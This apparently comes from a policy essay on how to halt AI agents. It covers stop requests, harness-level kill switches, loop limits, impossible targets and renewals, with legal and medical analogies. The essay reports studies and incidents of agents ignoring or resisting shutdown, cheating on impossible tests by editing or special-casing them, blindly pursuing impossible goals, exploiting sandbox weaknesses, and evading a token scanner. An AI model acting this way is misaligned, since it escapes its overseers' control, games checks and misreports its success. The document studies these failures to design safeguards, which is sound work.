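If agents stopped when told to, deployers might not need most of this machinery. Munirathinam tested this on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each agent had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest processes, then write a summary. After its first or second command, it received a message to halt at the operator's request. The message appeared in the command's output in 20 runs and in the conversation in another 20.

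The agents did not stop when asked in any of the 40 runs. They issued about 2.5 more commands on average, essentially the rest of the job. They never mentioned the request when it was embedded in command output. When it came through the conversation, they always acknowledged it but tended to finish the work first. The whole job took only about four steps, so some of these agents may have been wrapping up rather than ignoring the request.

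The result doesn't hold for every model. When Munirathinam repeated the version with the message in the command output, GPT-4o mini again stopped in none of 20 runs, but Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16, or 80%. With so few runs, Gemini's true rate could be anywhere between 56% and 94%.

The timing of the message may also matter. GPT-4o mini withdrew in all 20 trials in which a notice at login barred automated agents from the server, but it never stopped once it had begun work. If other models behave the same way, a deployer should run the completion test just before the agent starts its day's work, as the invoice script does at 2 a.m.

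These models are old by the standards of late 2026. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven newer ones differently, using recordings of agents working on two sets of programming tasks and in one set of real developers' sessions. They cut each recording at ten points, inserted one of six requests to stop at each cut, and recorded how the model responded, which made 63,000 tests. The model could ask a controller to check the request's digital signature before deciding.

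With this check available, the models failed to comply in 3.6% of tests on Terminal-Bench 2, 0.8% on the other set of programming tasks and 1.4% on the developers' sessions. Failing to comply meant refusing, asking for a delay or carrying on. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2. Its last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers hid an unauthorised stop request in a file or database result that the agent had to read.

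| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no way to check | Wrongly stopped for a hidden request, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Current models are thus much more willing to stop than the 0 out of 40 result suggests, at least when they can confirm who is asking. Without that check, Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the genuine requests and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most of the false ones, so a deployer has to choose which risk to accept. The invoice agent reads emails from people who owe money, any of whom could falsely claim that head office has ordered an immediate halt.

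In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of the responses that failed to comply with a stop request came after the controller had confirmed the request's signature. Some models gave unfinished work as their reason. Kimi K3, told to stop because it had used 95% of its token budget, wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". The models complied most often when the request explained that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the changes. This is encouraging for a completion rule, which also gives the agent a reason to think more work is pointless.

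Biyani and colleagues blocked any commands the models proposed, and they note that a reply of "terminate" doesn't establish that a process has shut down permanently. Their figures therefore measure the models' willingness to stop, which is only part of halting.

Some models have actively resisted being shut down in experiments. Munirathinam cites more than 100,000 trials by Schlatter and colleagues, in which several models interfered with a shutdown that would have interrupted their work. The highest rate of interference was 97%, even with an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models tested could count as evidence against widespread resistance. The 97% rate is a reason for deployers to test each model, but it is little help in predicting how a typical one will behave.

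Instructions given before the run can help agents stop when they should, but can also make them stop too early. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents stop an analysis when an earlier step on which the rest depends has failed. GPT-6 Astra handled 23% of these cases correctly. When the brief explained that a justified stop counted as completion and that invalid work would earn no credit, its score rose to 79%, but its score on cases where it should have continued fell from 82% to 67%. Even with permission to stop, twelve of the thirteen agents still scored below 50% on cases where they should have stopped.

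### Stopping the loop from outside

Munirathinam also built a stop that doesn't depend on the model complying. Code in the harness reads every tool result and ends the loop as soon as it finds the stop message, so the model never gets another turn. In a simulated task with six models, the code ended all 120 runs that contained a stop message and none of the 60 that didn't. When the same models received the message without this code in place, 28 of 120 runs (23%) stopped, and 20 of those were Gemini 2.5 Flash. The runs without enforcement took a total of 195 more actions after the message arrived.

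The perfect score is unsurprising because the code itself ends the loop. Munirathinam acknowledges that the result is "deterministic by construction". The experiment is still useful because it shows that the code handled the ways six models call tools. But the code had no control over anything outside the loop, such as Ash's two scripts, so the experiment doesn't show that the rest of a deployment stops.

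Ash also shows why a model can't provide this kind of stop by itself. During an argument in a chat channel, Ash said "I'm done responding" over a dozen times, but responded again whenever someone new addressed it. The harness kept passing on messages, and Ash had no way to mute them. If the harness had stopped passing them on, the conversation would have ended at once.

In the invoice firm's design, the code reacts to text in tool results, so a customer who pasted the stop message into an email could end the whole campaign. The firm should instead have the evaluator send the halt signal directly to the harness, through a channel that neither customers nor the agent can write to.

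Asking the agent to stop is still useful during the five minutes in which it finishes a half-entered record. A request is also useful for subagents that another company runs on its own servers, because the firm can't end their loops itself. It can ask the other company to end them, and revoke any access it has given the subagents.

The technical means to stop an agent are often missing. Perez had two language models independently code 1,213 incidents in which AI caused harm, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop would have been possible, the missing element was usually technical capacity for agents and legal authority for harms such as fraud and deepfakes.

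### Limits around the wrong loop

If the evaluator fails, the hard bound should end the run, but only if it covers the loop that is repeating. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could run forever. The projects were all public, written in Python and built with one of eight common frameworks.

Their tool, IAL-Scan, examines the code without running it. It translates each project into a common description of its model calls, tool calls, stored text and limits. It uses this description to build a graph of which steps can lead to which others, including steps the framework performs automatically, such as handing a task to another agent. Any closed path in the graph is a possible endless loop. The tool keeps the paths that could repeatedly call a model or tool, or keep adding to the stored text, and checks whether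 a limit applies to the whole path.

This produced 340 candidates. GPT-5.5 filtered out likely false alarms, leaving 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of those by hand, in 47 projects. The most common cause, with 17 cases, was code that retried after an error with no cap on attempts. Another 16 involved repeated tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns.

Most of the frameworks offer limits that would have prevented such loops. Developers had left them out, switched them off, set them to ineffective values or put them in the wrong place. Many loops had an exit, but it depended on what the model wrote. In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, the code responded to an empty reply by adding "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calling the model again. If the model kept returning nothing, the code would keep calling it, and the conversation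 would grow longer each time.

A limit on an inner loop may not limit the agent's total work. Suppose the invoice agent hands each reminder to a drafting subagent with a cap of 20 turns, and a second subagent reviews the draft. If the reviewer rejects it, the drafting subagent starts again with another 20 turns. After 100 rejections, it could have used 2,000 turns without exceeding its cap. A limit of 5,000 tool calls therefore has to count every call in the deployment, including calls by subagents and in repeated attempts.

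The 47 projects are 0.7% of those searched, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how common the fault is. The tool can miss loops, and Hou and colleagues confirmed seven more among the alerts from two other methods. They also looked for code that could run forever, which doesn't show that it had. The method's speed may matter more to a regulator than the percentage. The analysis took about 31 seconds per project on the 264 projects that contained candidates, so a deployer could repeat it whenever the code changed.

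### A failure rate for landmines

No halting mechanism will work every time, so a law could specify how often it may fail. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), an international agreement on landmines, sets such limits for anti-personnel mines fired from artillery or dropped from aircraft. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that makes it inoperable when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

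Of 10,000 mines, then, up to 1,000 could survive the self-destruct mechanism, but only 10 could survive both. If the self-destruct mechanism does nothing more after day 30, the backup has to disable 99% of the remaining mines:

$$0.10 \times 0.01 = 0.001$$

Neither mechanism has to be nearly perfect, as long as the backup still works on the mines where self-destruction failed.

An agent could have a similar backup. The harness would carry out the orderly halt, and the agent's credentials would expire every midnight unless the harness renewed them. If the harness crashed halfway through the halt, the renewals would stop, and a script left running would lose access to customer records within a day, even if nobody noticed the crash.

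An inspector could also test such a standard more cheaply than an army can test mines. Being 95% confident that a halt fails less than once in 1,000 times would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 5%. A deployer could run these trials overnight on a made-up ledger. By the same calculation, 120 successes out of 120 would rule out only failure rates above about 2.5%.

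The comparison with mines has limits. Mines of one type are nearly identical, and a faulty fuse in one doesn't affect the next. But ten thousand agents deployed on the same harness could all halt correctly for a year and then all fail after one bad update, so the trials would have to be repeated after every change. Unlike a mine, an agent can also start other agents or scripts, or pass its task to someone else, so a trial would have to count a leftover script as a failure even if the main loop had ended.

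The treaty's figures also depend on time alone. A separate rule for other remotely delivered mines, such as those aimed at vehicles, calls for a backup designed to stop the mine from working when it "no longer serves the military purpose" for which it was laid. But this rule contains no failure rate and applies only "to the extent feasible". A mine cannot detect whether a battle is over, but the invoice harness can read the bank statement, so a law could attach a failure rate to completion as well as to the deadline.

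Some mines will remain despite the mechanisms, so the treaty also makes the government in control of the territory responsible for clearing them, according to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office. Whoever laid the mines must record where they are and share the records after the fighting, with some exceptions for security. An agent can also leave work on someone else's systems, like the letters in the printer's queue. The printer can delete them, but only the deployer knows that they should be deleted, so the deployer needs a register of everything the agent has started. A harness can compile one from the agent's tool calls, provided that the agent can't start processes any other way. Ash could run any command on its server, so a register that recorded only approved tools would have missed both of its scripts.

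## Targets that cannot be reached

The agent begins an orderly halt when the nightly count reaches the target or the deadline arrives. Suppose the firm had declared a target of "100% paid" instead of 380 invoices, and six of the 400 invoices belonged to bankrupt customers. The count could never exceed 394, so the agent would keep writing to customers until day 60, or indefinitely if there were no deadline. The firm would still formally comply, because its declaration contains a number, a data source and an evaluator.

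### Evasion, optimism and bad luck

A firm that knew about the six bankruptcies when it signed the declaration has probably evaded the rule. It wanted a collection agent that runs all the time and chose a test that allowed that.

Another firm might choose 100% in good faith because nearly everyone paid last year, without realising how demanding the target is. Even if each customer had a 99% chance of paying, independently of the others, the chance of all 400 paying would be 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 1.8%.

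A more careful firm might declare a target of 380. If its largest customer then goes bankrupt on day 20 with 30 invoices unpaid, the firm can settle at most 370.

All three runs end with a count below the target on day 60, so an inspector can't tell them apart from the log alone. The inspector would have to find out what each firm knew and when, for example from the dates of the bankruptcy notices. The first firm deserves a penalty, and the second needs a better estimate. The third needs a way to end the run on day 20, because its agent would otherwise spend forty more days pursuing a target that had become impossible.

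### What agents do when a test cannot pass

A completion test that is impossible to pass honestly can be worse than no test. Without a test, an agent usually stops when it has nothing left to try. If the test is impossible, the harness sends the agent back to work every time it tries to stop, and the agent can pass only by cheating.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often coding agents cheat to pass tests. It took existing programming tasks and altered the tests to contradict the written specification. In one task, the correct answer to a counting problem was 2, but the altered test required 3. In the main experiments, the models were told not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one, so any model that passed had broken its instructions.

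Each of 103 short problems and 349 larger tasks from real software projects came in two versions. The first changed a single expected answer, and the second added a test that contradicted an existing one. On the larger tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time in the first version and 54% in the second. On the first version of the short problems, it cheated only 2.9% of the time.

Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected result, or redefined equality so that a value matched any text. Making the tests read-only stopped the edits but not the other methods. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but the models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

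The invoice declaration has similar gaps. Its third clause prevents the agent from editing the script, but its first counts any signed payment plan as a settled invoice. The agent could offer a struggling customer a plan of £1 a month for fifty years. If it had permission to cancel invoices, it could also wait until 360 were settled and then cancel 20 of the rest, lowering the required number to 360. The firm should set minimum terms for payment plans and let only the credit manager cancel invoices.

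Repeated attempts make cheating somewhat more likely. When Zhong and colleagues let models submit up to ten times and told them which tests had failed, the average cheating rate on the larger tasks with contradictory tests rose from 33% to 38%. The invoice agent similarly gets a new count every night for up to 60 nights.

Agents also pursue impossible goals when there is no test to cheat. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that operate a desktop computer and called this tendency blind goal-directedness. Thirty of its 90 tasks had contradictory or impossible goals, such as reserving 20,000 gigabytes on a 54-gigabyte disk. Some agents that failed at this in the ordinary disk program tried riskier system commands, which sometimes left the virtual computer unable to start.

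A language model judged whether each agent had blindly set out to pursue the goal and whether it had carried it out. Across nine models, the agents set out to pursue 87.4% of the contradictory or impossible goals and carried out 28.9%. The second figure is low partly because nearly half of these tasks can't be completed. Across all 90 tasks, the average rate of blind pursuit was 80.8%. Telling the agents to reflect before each step reduced this rate from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1.

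The researchers refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably produced the behaviour, so these rates don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 noted that the disk request was "both unsafe and unrealistic" but continued because the user had asked for it. An invoice agent could likewise work out that a bankrupt customer won't pay and send another reminder anyway.

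### Newer models

More recent models cheat less, but they still cheat. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The older Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% without such a prompt and 37.5% with one. On impossible desktop tasks, Mythos Preview cheated 13.3% of the time without such a prompt and 3.8% with one.

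An agent first has to notice that its task is impossible. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* by removing the tools that every successful run of a task had used. They made 1,036 tasks this way, such as a payment task with no payment tool. A manual check of a sample confirmed that about 94% were impossible. They instructed the models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, and to reply "STOP" if a necessary tool was missing.

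GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead with 23.5% of the tasks, and Qwen3.5-9B, the worst of the nine models, with 73.9%. Splitting the work between a planner and an executor reduced the average from 54.6% to 17.5%. These tools were missing from the start, and the instructions told the models to look for the problem. An invoice agent that lost access to the payment system on day 20 would probably have a harder task, because it would have to notice the change while working.

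Models built for long tasks may also try harder to get past obstacles. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that often kept trying when its sandbox, the restricted environment it ran in, blocked an action. Earlier models would stop and return to the user. In one test, the model was instructed to post its results only on Slack, but a public benchmark's instructions called for posting them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. In another test, a scanner blocked a login token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran.

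Both cases show how far such a model may go when it has no permitted way to reach its goal, although neither goal was unreachable in the way that "100% paid" is. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and later restored limited access, with a monitor that tracks the whole run and can pause it.

Impossible tasks also contributed to a much more serious incident that July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a cybersecurity test. Willison identifies the test's impossible tasks as the trigger. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, reports that 22% of the tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these accounted for 93% of the agents' discussion on their improvised message board. In its own review, OpenAI listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among four contributing patterns.

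### A way to report that the task is impossible

A law could require such an exit, like the "impossible" verdict in Claude Code's /goal. Zhong and colleagues tested one that let models end a run by flagging the task for a human. On the larger tasks with contradictory tests, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Gomez tested a reporting tool on eight newer models, using nine programming problems that could be solved but had faulty tests. The models cheated in 23.6% of runs with no safeguards, 15.0% with the tool, 9.7% with a written policy against cheating, and 5.3% with both. The share of problems they solved hardly changed (50.6% with no safeguards and 52.5% with both), so the tool didn't seem to make them give up on work they could do. Gomez had left out six models that rarely cheated, so 23.6% is too high an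 estimate for models in general. Two Gemini models did all the cheating that remained with both safeguards.

The wording of the rule matters more when a task really is impossible. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a student report from Uppsala University, Matter (2026) asked agents to set up software that needed a package they could not legitimately obtain. The software's tests could pass only if an agent faked the package or changed the tests. The table shows how often this happened in each model's 16 runs.

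| What Matter added | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| The tool and a general policy against cheating | 16 | 5 |
| The tool and a policy that also banned replacement packages | 2 | 0 |
| A direct instruction to stop and not to replace the package | 3 | 0 |
| That instruction, the tool, and an automatic end to the run after a report | 0 | 0 |

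Neither model used the tool when it was the only addition. With the direct instruction alone, Qwen cheated in only 3 of its 16 runs, but it kept working until the 60-step limit in the other 13. It stopped properly only in the last condition, where 15 of 16 runs ended with a report of failure. Matter didn't test that condition without the automatic end, so the experiment doesn't show how much the automatic end contributed. On a task that could be completed, every run succeeded and no agent reported a problem.

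The agent's other instructions can stop the exit from working. Repo2Run is an existing agent that reminds the model after every step to pass the tests. Even with all the measures from the last row and a proper reporting tool, 13 of its 16 runs still cheated. None did after Matter removed the reminder and replaced the main prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing. A nightly message telling the invoice agent that it is still 40 invoices short could also undermine the exit. The firm could leave out the number, since the website agent in Park and Choi's pilot did almost as well when it learned only whether its changes had been accepted.

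At the invoice firm, the agent could report that the firm's largest customer is bankrupt and that the target of 380 is out of reach. The harness would pause the agent at once, and the credit manager would check the bankruptcy notice. The manager could then end the run, which the firm would record as "impossible" rather than "complete", or cancel the 30 invoices, which would lower the target to 350.

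This helps firms that were optimistic or unlucky. It does little to stop a firm that wants its agent to keep running, because that firm can reject every report. But each rejected report would be dated proof that the firm knew its target was impossible.

### How clinical trials stop for futility

If a target is numerical, the harness doesn't have to rely on the agent to notice that it can't be reached. People who run clinical trials have long calculated whether a trial still has a realistic chance of success. *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), an international guideline known as ICH E9, gives three reasons for stopping a trial early: the treatment is clearly better, a worthwhile difference has become unlikely (which statisticians call futility), or the side effects are unacceptable. Under the guideline, the trial's protocol, which sets out its design, should describe the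 rules for stopping.

A common measure of futility is conditional power, the probability that the trial will succeed given its results so far and an assumption about the remaining patients. Suppose a small trial succeeds if at least 30 of 60 patients respond to a drug, and 12 of the first 30 have responded. It then needs 18 more responses from the other 30. If n patients remain, the trial needs m more responses, and each patient responds independently with probability p, the conditional power is

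$$CP=\sum_{k=m}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

The result is 58% if the researchers assume the 60% response rate they had hoped for, but only 2% if they assume the 40% they have seen so far. A protocol might recommend stopping if the result is below 10% or 20%, but it also has to specify which value of p to assume, because in this case that choice decides whether the trial continues.

The people running a trial have an interest in choosing the more hopeful assumption. Many large trials therefore have an independent data monitoring committee, which sees interim results that the investigators don't and advises the sponsor whether to continue. In its guidance on these committees, the US Food and Drug Administration doesn't expect every trial to have one. The invoice firm could give the job to its script and have an outside accountant approve the assumptions before the run.

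Suppose 340 invoices have been settled by day 30, so the agent needs 40 of the remaining 60. If the firm's records show that half of all invoices still open at that age are settled within another 30 days, the conditional power is below 1%, and the run should end a month early. If the firm assumes 70% instead, the conditional power is 76% and the agent continues. For a target of "100% paid", the conditional power is zero from the first night if the script accounts for the bankruptcies.

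The formula also assumes that customers pay independently of one another. A recession could make many of them miss payments together, so the firm should treat the result as an estimate.

Stopping rules don't cover every way a trial can fail. *Prevalence, Characteristics, and Publication of Discontinued Randomized Trials* (Kasenda et al., 2014) followed 1,017 trials approved by ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada. Researchers discontinued 253 of them, most often because they couldn't recruit enough patients, and reported only 96 of these discontinuations to the ethics committee. Stegert and colleagues (2016) later compared trial protocols with publications, and their results suggested that most discontinuations didn't result from a planned interim analysis or stopping rule.

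Agent deployments will probably also fail for reasons that no formula covers, so the agent still needs a general way to stop. The low reporting rate is a reason for the harness to send the final report automatically.

### A baseline and a deadline

Conditional power is only as reliable as the assumption behind it. The declaration should therefore include a feasibility statement that compares the target with past results for similar work. Suppose the firm's clerks settled 372 of every 400 similar invoices within 60 days last year, and 384 of every 400 in their best quarter. A target of 380 would be ambitious but has a precedent, while a target of 400 would need an explanation. Writing the statement would make an optimistic firm check its records. If a firm had chosen its target in bad faith, an inspector could compare the statement with the ledger.

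The firm could still pick a flattering comparison, such as a quarter with unusually reliable customers. For a new kind of task there may be no past results, in which case the firm could run a short trial on 40 invoices first, or state that it is guessing and accept a shorter deadline. An inspector needs to worry mainly about targets that are too high, because a low target makes the agent stop sooner, unless the firm restarts it with a higher one.

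The deadline must apply whatever the test, the agent or the credit manager decides. It limits what a firm can gain from an impossible target. If the agent would have reached 380 on day 41, declaring a target of "100% paid" gains the firm nineteen days of extra reminders under a 60-day deadline. Under a 3,000-day deadline it would gain about eight years, so the feasibility statement should justify the deadline too. If the clerks collected almost nothing after day 60 last year, the firm would struggle to defend a longer run.

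### When most runs time out

A regulator could also look for patterns across a deployer's runs. If more than half ended at the deadline, the law could presume that the deployer had chosen unreachable targets unless it showed otherwise. This would catch a firm that declared "100% paid" every month, even if each declaration looked plausible by itself.

The presumption would also catch some honest firms. A firm that runs twelve campaigns a year, each with a 60% chance of reaching its target, has a 16% chance of missing seven or more. If each campaign had an 80% chance of success, the risk would be only 0.4%. The presumption would thus encourage firms to set easier targets. That is acceptable in debt collection, but elsewhere it could discourage deployers from attempting difficult work. For a deployer with only one or two runs, the statistic means very little.

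A dishonest firm could hide its long runs among many trivial ones. A hundred runs that each chased one reliable customer would finish quickly and bring the share of runs that time out well below half. Counting the agent's actions instead of its runs would make this harder, since those hundred runs might produce only a few hundred messages.

The presumption would do the most harm in research. OpenAI's guide to Goals describes Codex trying to reproduce a finance paper on hedging with neural networks. Codex rebuilt several results approximately but couldn't repeat the original experiments exactly, because the paper doesn't provide the random seeds, training data or saved models. If the completion test had been "reproduce every result exactly", the run could only have timed out or ended as blocked, even though Codex did useful work and reported it honestly.

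The Goal in the example instead asked Codex to attempt every main result and end with a report that separated what it had reproduced from what was blocked. Codex could pass that test even though part of the paper could not be reproduced. Where researchers can't define a result this way, as in an open-ended search for a proof, they can declare a budget, and the regulator should leave such runs out of the count. It should also leave out runs that ended by the "impossible" exit, or deployers would have a reason to ignore their agents' reports that a task is impossible and let them run until time runs out.

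## Targets that restart

A deadline or an "impossible" verdict ends a run, but nothing so far prevents the deployer from starting another. Suppose the invoice agent settles 380 of its 400 invoices on day 41 and halts. The next morning, the firm starts a new run for the remaining 20 with the same 95% target. The agent settles 19 and halts, and the firm starts a third run for the last invoice. Every declaration is valid and every halt is on time, but the agent has pursued all 400 invoices, including the difficult ones that the threshold should have left to staff.

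A renewal is a new run started for the same continuing purpose, or a reset of an old run's limits. A completion rule that ignores renewals controls each run but not how long the agent works in total.

### Runs that end in a routine that doesn't

Some products start new runs automatically, like the Claude Code routines in which each task ends but the routine continues until someone turns it off. In an example from Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* (2026), Claude checks a feedback channel every hour and works until it has dealt with every bug report it found on that run. Left on for a year, this routine would run 8,760 times, each time with a proper completion test.

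These routines run on Anthropic's servers, so they continue when the user's laptop is closed, and they never pause to ask for approval. According to Anthropic's *Automate work with routines*, a request from another program or an event on the code-hosting site GitHub can also start a routine, and each matching event opens a new session. One suggested routine copies every change in a code library to a parallel library in another language. If a second routine copied changes back, and both libraries accepted them automatically, the two routines could keep triggering each other even though every session ended normally. A green mark beside a run means only that the session started and exited without a technical fault, according to the documentation, so it doesn't show that the agent completed its task.

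Renewal can also defeat the limits on a run. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code keeps an unfinished goal when the user resumes a session but resets its counts. A goal that had used 19 turns on Friday would therefore start from zero on Monday. This is convenient for a programmer continuing after a weekend, but a legal limit of 20 turns would have little effect if it reset the same way.

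The invoice declaration has this weakness too. Its fourth clause pauses the agent after a fifth complaint. If the firm starts a new run every month and each run attracts four complaints, customers will complain 48 times in a year without triggering a review.

Recurring tasks within a Claude Code session delete themselves after seven days, which Anthropic says limits how long a forgotten loop can run. Users who need more time can cancel the task and create it again, or move it to a more durable scheduler, so the expiry stops only forgotten loops. Claude can also create these tasks itself, so an agent with suitable instructions could renew its own task every six days.

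GitHub's *Ephemerals* describes a stricter arrangement for agents that run inside code repositories. A setting called "stop-after" prevents new runs once a deadline has passed. Rebuilding the agent's configuration doesn't change the stored deadline unless the developer adds an explicit option to refresh it. A developer could put that option in a script, but the default at least prevents accidental extensions. The setting doesn't limit the length of a run, so one already under way at the deadline may finish.

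### Always-on agents

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines an always-on agent as one whose behaviour depends on information it has kept from earlier work. A customer-support agent that carries a case across many sessions is always-on even if it is idle for most of the day. The information it keeps may include open commitments, access keys and triggers for future action. If the invoice agent kept a note that a customer had promised to pay on 1 September, along with a trigger for that date, it could restart weeks after it appeared to have halted completely.

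In the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, researchers paid more attention to how agents accumulate and retrieve such information than to how agents discard it. The survey presents this collection as an overview of the subject, not a complete count.

OpenClaw, the open-source assistant behind Ash and Flux, wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default and prompts it to follow a checklist. If nothing needs attention, the agent returns a fixed phrase, which the software hides from the user. That makes 48 short turns a day, most of which may go unnoticed. The agent can edit the checklist, so it could add a task and start it half an hour later. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents rarely used this freedom and usually asked people for instructions. But software faults often kept scheduled tasks from starting during the study, and the models date from early 2026, so later agents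 may behave differently.

The number of people using such agents is uncertain. Shapira and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks. The figure suggests considerable interest, but it doesn't measure how many of those agents are still running or doing useful work.

Sometimes the software supplies the next task as well. If a Claude Code user starts a loop without an instruction, Claude first continues any unfinished work and looks after the current code change. When nothing is pending, which would be a natural test of completion, Claude looks for bugs or simplifies code. Anthropic limits the loop to these kinds of work, and Claude can end it when it judges the task complete.

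### The same target again, or a higher one

An agent that answers today's support tickets will have new work tomorrow because customers will send new tickets. Its target stays the same, and a year of daily runs puts no more pressure on anyone than a single run. The danger is that the routine continues after it has stopped being useful, for example because the company has withdrawn the product.

GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) describes an agent of this kind called jsweep, which cleans one JavaScript file a day from one folder, "one file at a time, forever". It starts with files marked for the type checker to ignore. jsweep could stop this part of its work when no file in the folder carries that marker, and resume only if someone adds another marker. Many routines that seem endless may have a similar stopping point that nobody has written down.

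A target that becomes harder at every renewal has a different effect. Suppose the invoice firm's customers have 30 days to pay but take 60 on average. The agent's first monthly run has to keep the average at 60 days, and each renewal lowers the target by 5%. After n renewals, the target in days is

$$T_n = 60 \times 0.95^n$$

| Renewal | Target for average payment time | What it means for the average customer |
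|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 days | Pays 30 days late |
| 6th | 44.1 days | Pays 14 days late |
| 13th | 30.8 days | Pays about a day late |
| 14th | 29.3 days | Pays slightly early |
| 24th | 17.5 days | Pays more than 12 days early |

No single step looks unreasonable. The largest is three days, and the step from the thirteenth renewal to the fourteenth is only a day and a half. But the agent's job changes at the fourteenth. Before that, it could reach its target by getting late payers to pay on time. From then on, it needs customers to pay before they have to, so it must offer discounts or put pressure on people who have done nothing wrong.

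The formula also never reaches zero, so the firm can always set a lower target. Eventually the targets become unreachable and the runs start to time out. Until then, the series of runs behaves much like a maximiser that pauses once a month, because each run stops at its threshold but the firm never accepts any level as good enough.

A firm may have good reasons to raise a target. It might start cautiously because it has no past results, or discover that a new payment system makes faster payment easy. Its first declaration should state where the series will end, for example at an average of 30 days, so that an inspector can compare each new target with that figure. Comparing each target only with the previous month's would show a 5% change every time.

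### How US law renews a wiretap

American law has dealt with renewals for decades in wiretapping, which nobody wants to continue by default. When police ask to listen to a suspect's calls, they can't know how long they will need, and the suspect can't object because the order is secret. The U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, section 2518 of title 18, therefore combines a completion test with a time limit. Under subsection (5), every order must end when the police attain the authorised objective, "or in any event in thirty days". The thirty days begin when interception starts or ten days after the judge signs the order, whichever is earlier, so the police can't save an order for later.

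An application to intercept conversations must state how long the police need. If they want to continue after they first obtain the kind of conversation they described, they must give facts showing probable cause to believe that more will follow. The order then specifies whether interception ends automatically at the first such conversation. A rule for AI agents could similarly require the deployer to explain in advance why an agent should continue after its first success.

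Getting an extension is much like getting a new order. The police must file another application, and the judge must again find probable cause and that ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous. The police must also report what they have obtained so far, or reasonably explain why they have obtained nothing. Each extension may last only as long as the judge considers necessary, up to thirty days. The judge can require progress reports in between.

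Courts can exclude evidence that the police obtain outside the terms of an order, so the police lose much of the benefit of overrunning it. Punch and Jurists' digest of a federal case, *U.S. v. Gangi* (1999), reports that the court excluded recordings from the thirty-first day because it read "thirty days" as calendar days, not as thirty 24-hour periods that might run into another day.

The published figures show how often judges grant more time.

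| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wiretaps authorised | 2,297 | 1,735 |
| Extensions authorised | 1,600 | 1,242 |
| Average length of an original order | 30 days | 30 days |
| Average length of an extension | 30 days | 30 days |
| Average time in operation | 47 days | 47 days |
| Longest federal wiretap | 212 days, 7 extensions | 330 days, 10 extensions |
| Longest state wiretap | 683 days, 24 extensions | 327 days, 10 extensions |

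In both 2024 and 2025, judges authorised about seven extensions for every ten wiretaps (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, *Wiretap Report 2024* and *Wiretap Report 2025*). Some wiretaps had several extensions, so this doesn't mean that 70% continued past the first thirty days.

The averages suggest that applicants and judges treat the maximum as the normal length, as satellite operators did with their 25-year limit, even though the statute allows no more time than necessary. The reports count the extensions that judges granted police, but not the requests they refused, so they don't show how critically judges read the applications.

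Nevertheless, most wiretaps end fairly soon, since the average is 47 days. Judges' scrutiny may be one reason. Another is probably money, because the average wiretap with reported costs in 2025 cost $92,963. An agent's renewal might cost a few pounds, so most of the restraint would have to come from paperwork and review. With no limit on the number of extensions, the case in Queens, New York, reached 683 days through 24 separate decisions, each covering a month at most.

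### How EU law limits successive job contracts

European employment law deals with the opposite problem. An employer can hire someone on an eight-month contract and offer another each time one ends, keeping the worker in a permanent role without the protection of a permanent job.

Directive 1999/70/EC puts into force an agreement between European employers' and workers' organisations. Clause 5 requires countries without equivalent protection to adopt one or more of three measures: objective reasons that justify each renewal of a fixed-term contract, a maximum total duration, or a maximum number of renewals. German law, for instance, generally allows employers to give new employees fixed-term contracts without a stated reason for up to two years, with at most three renewals in that time.

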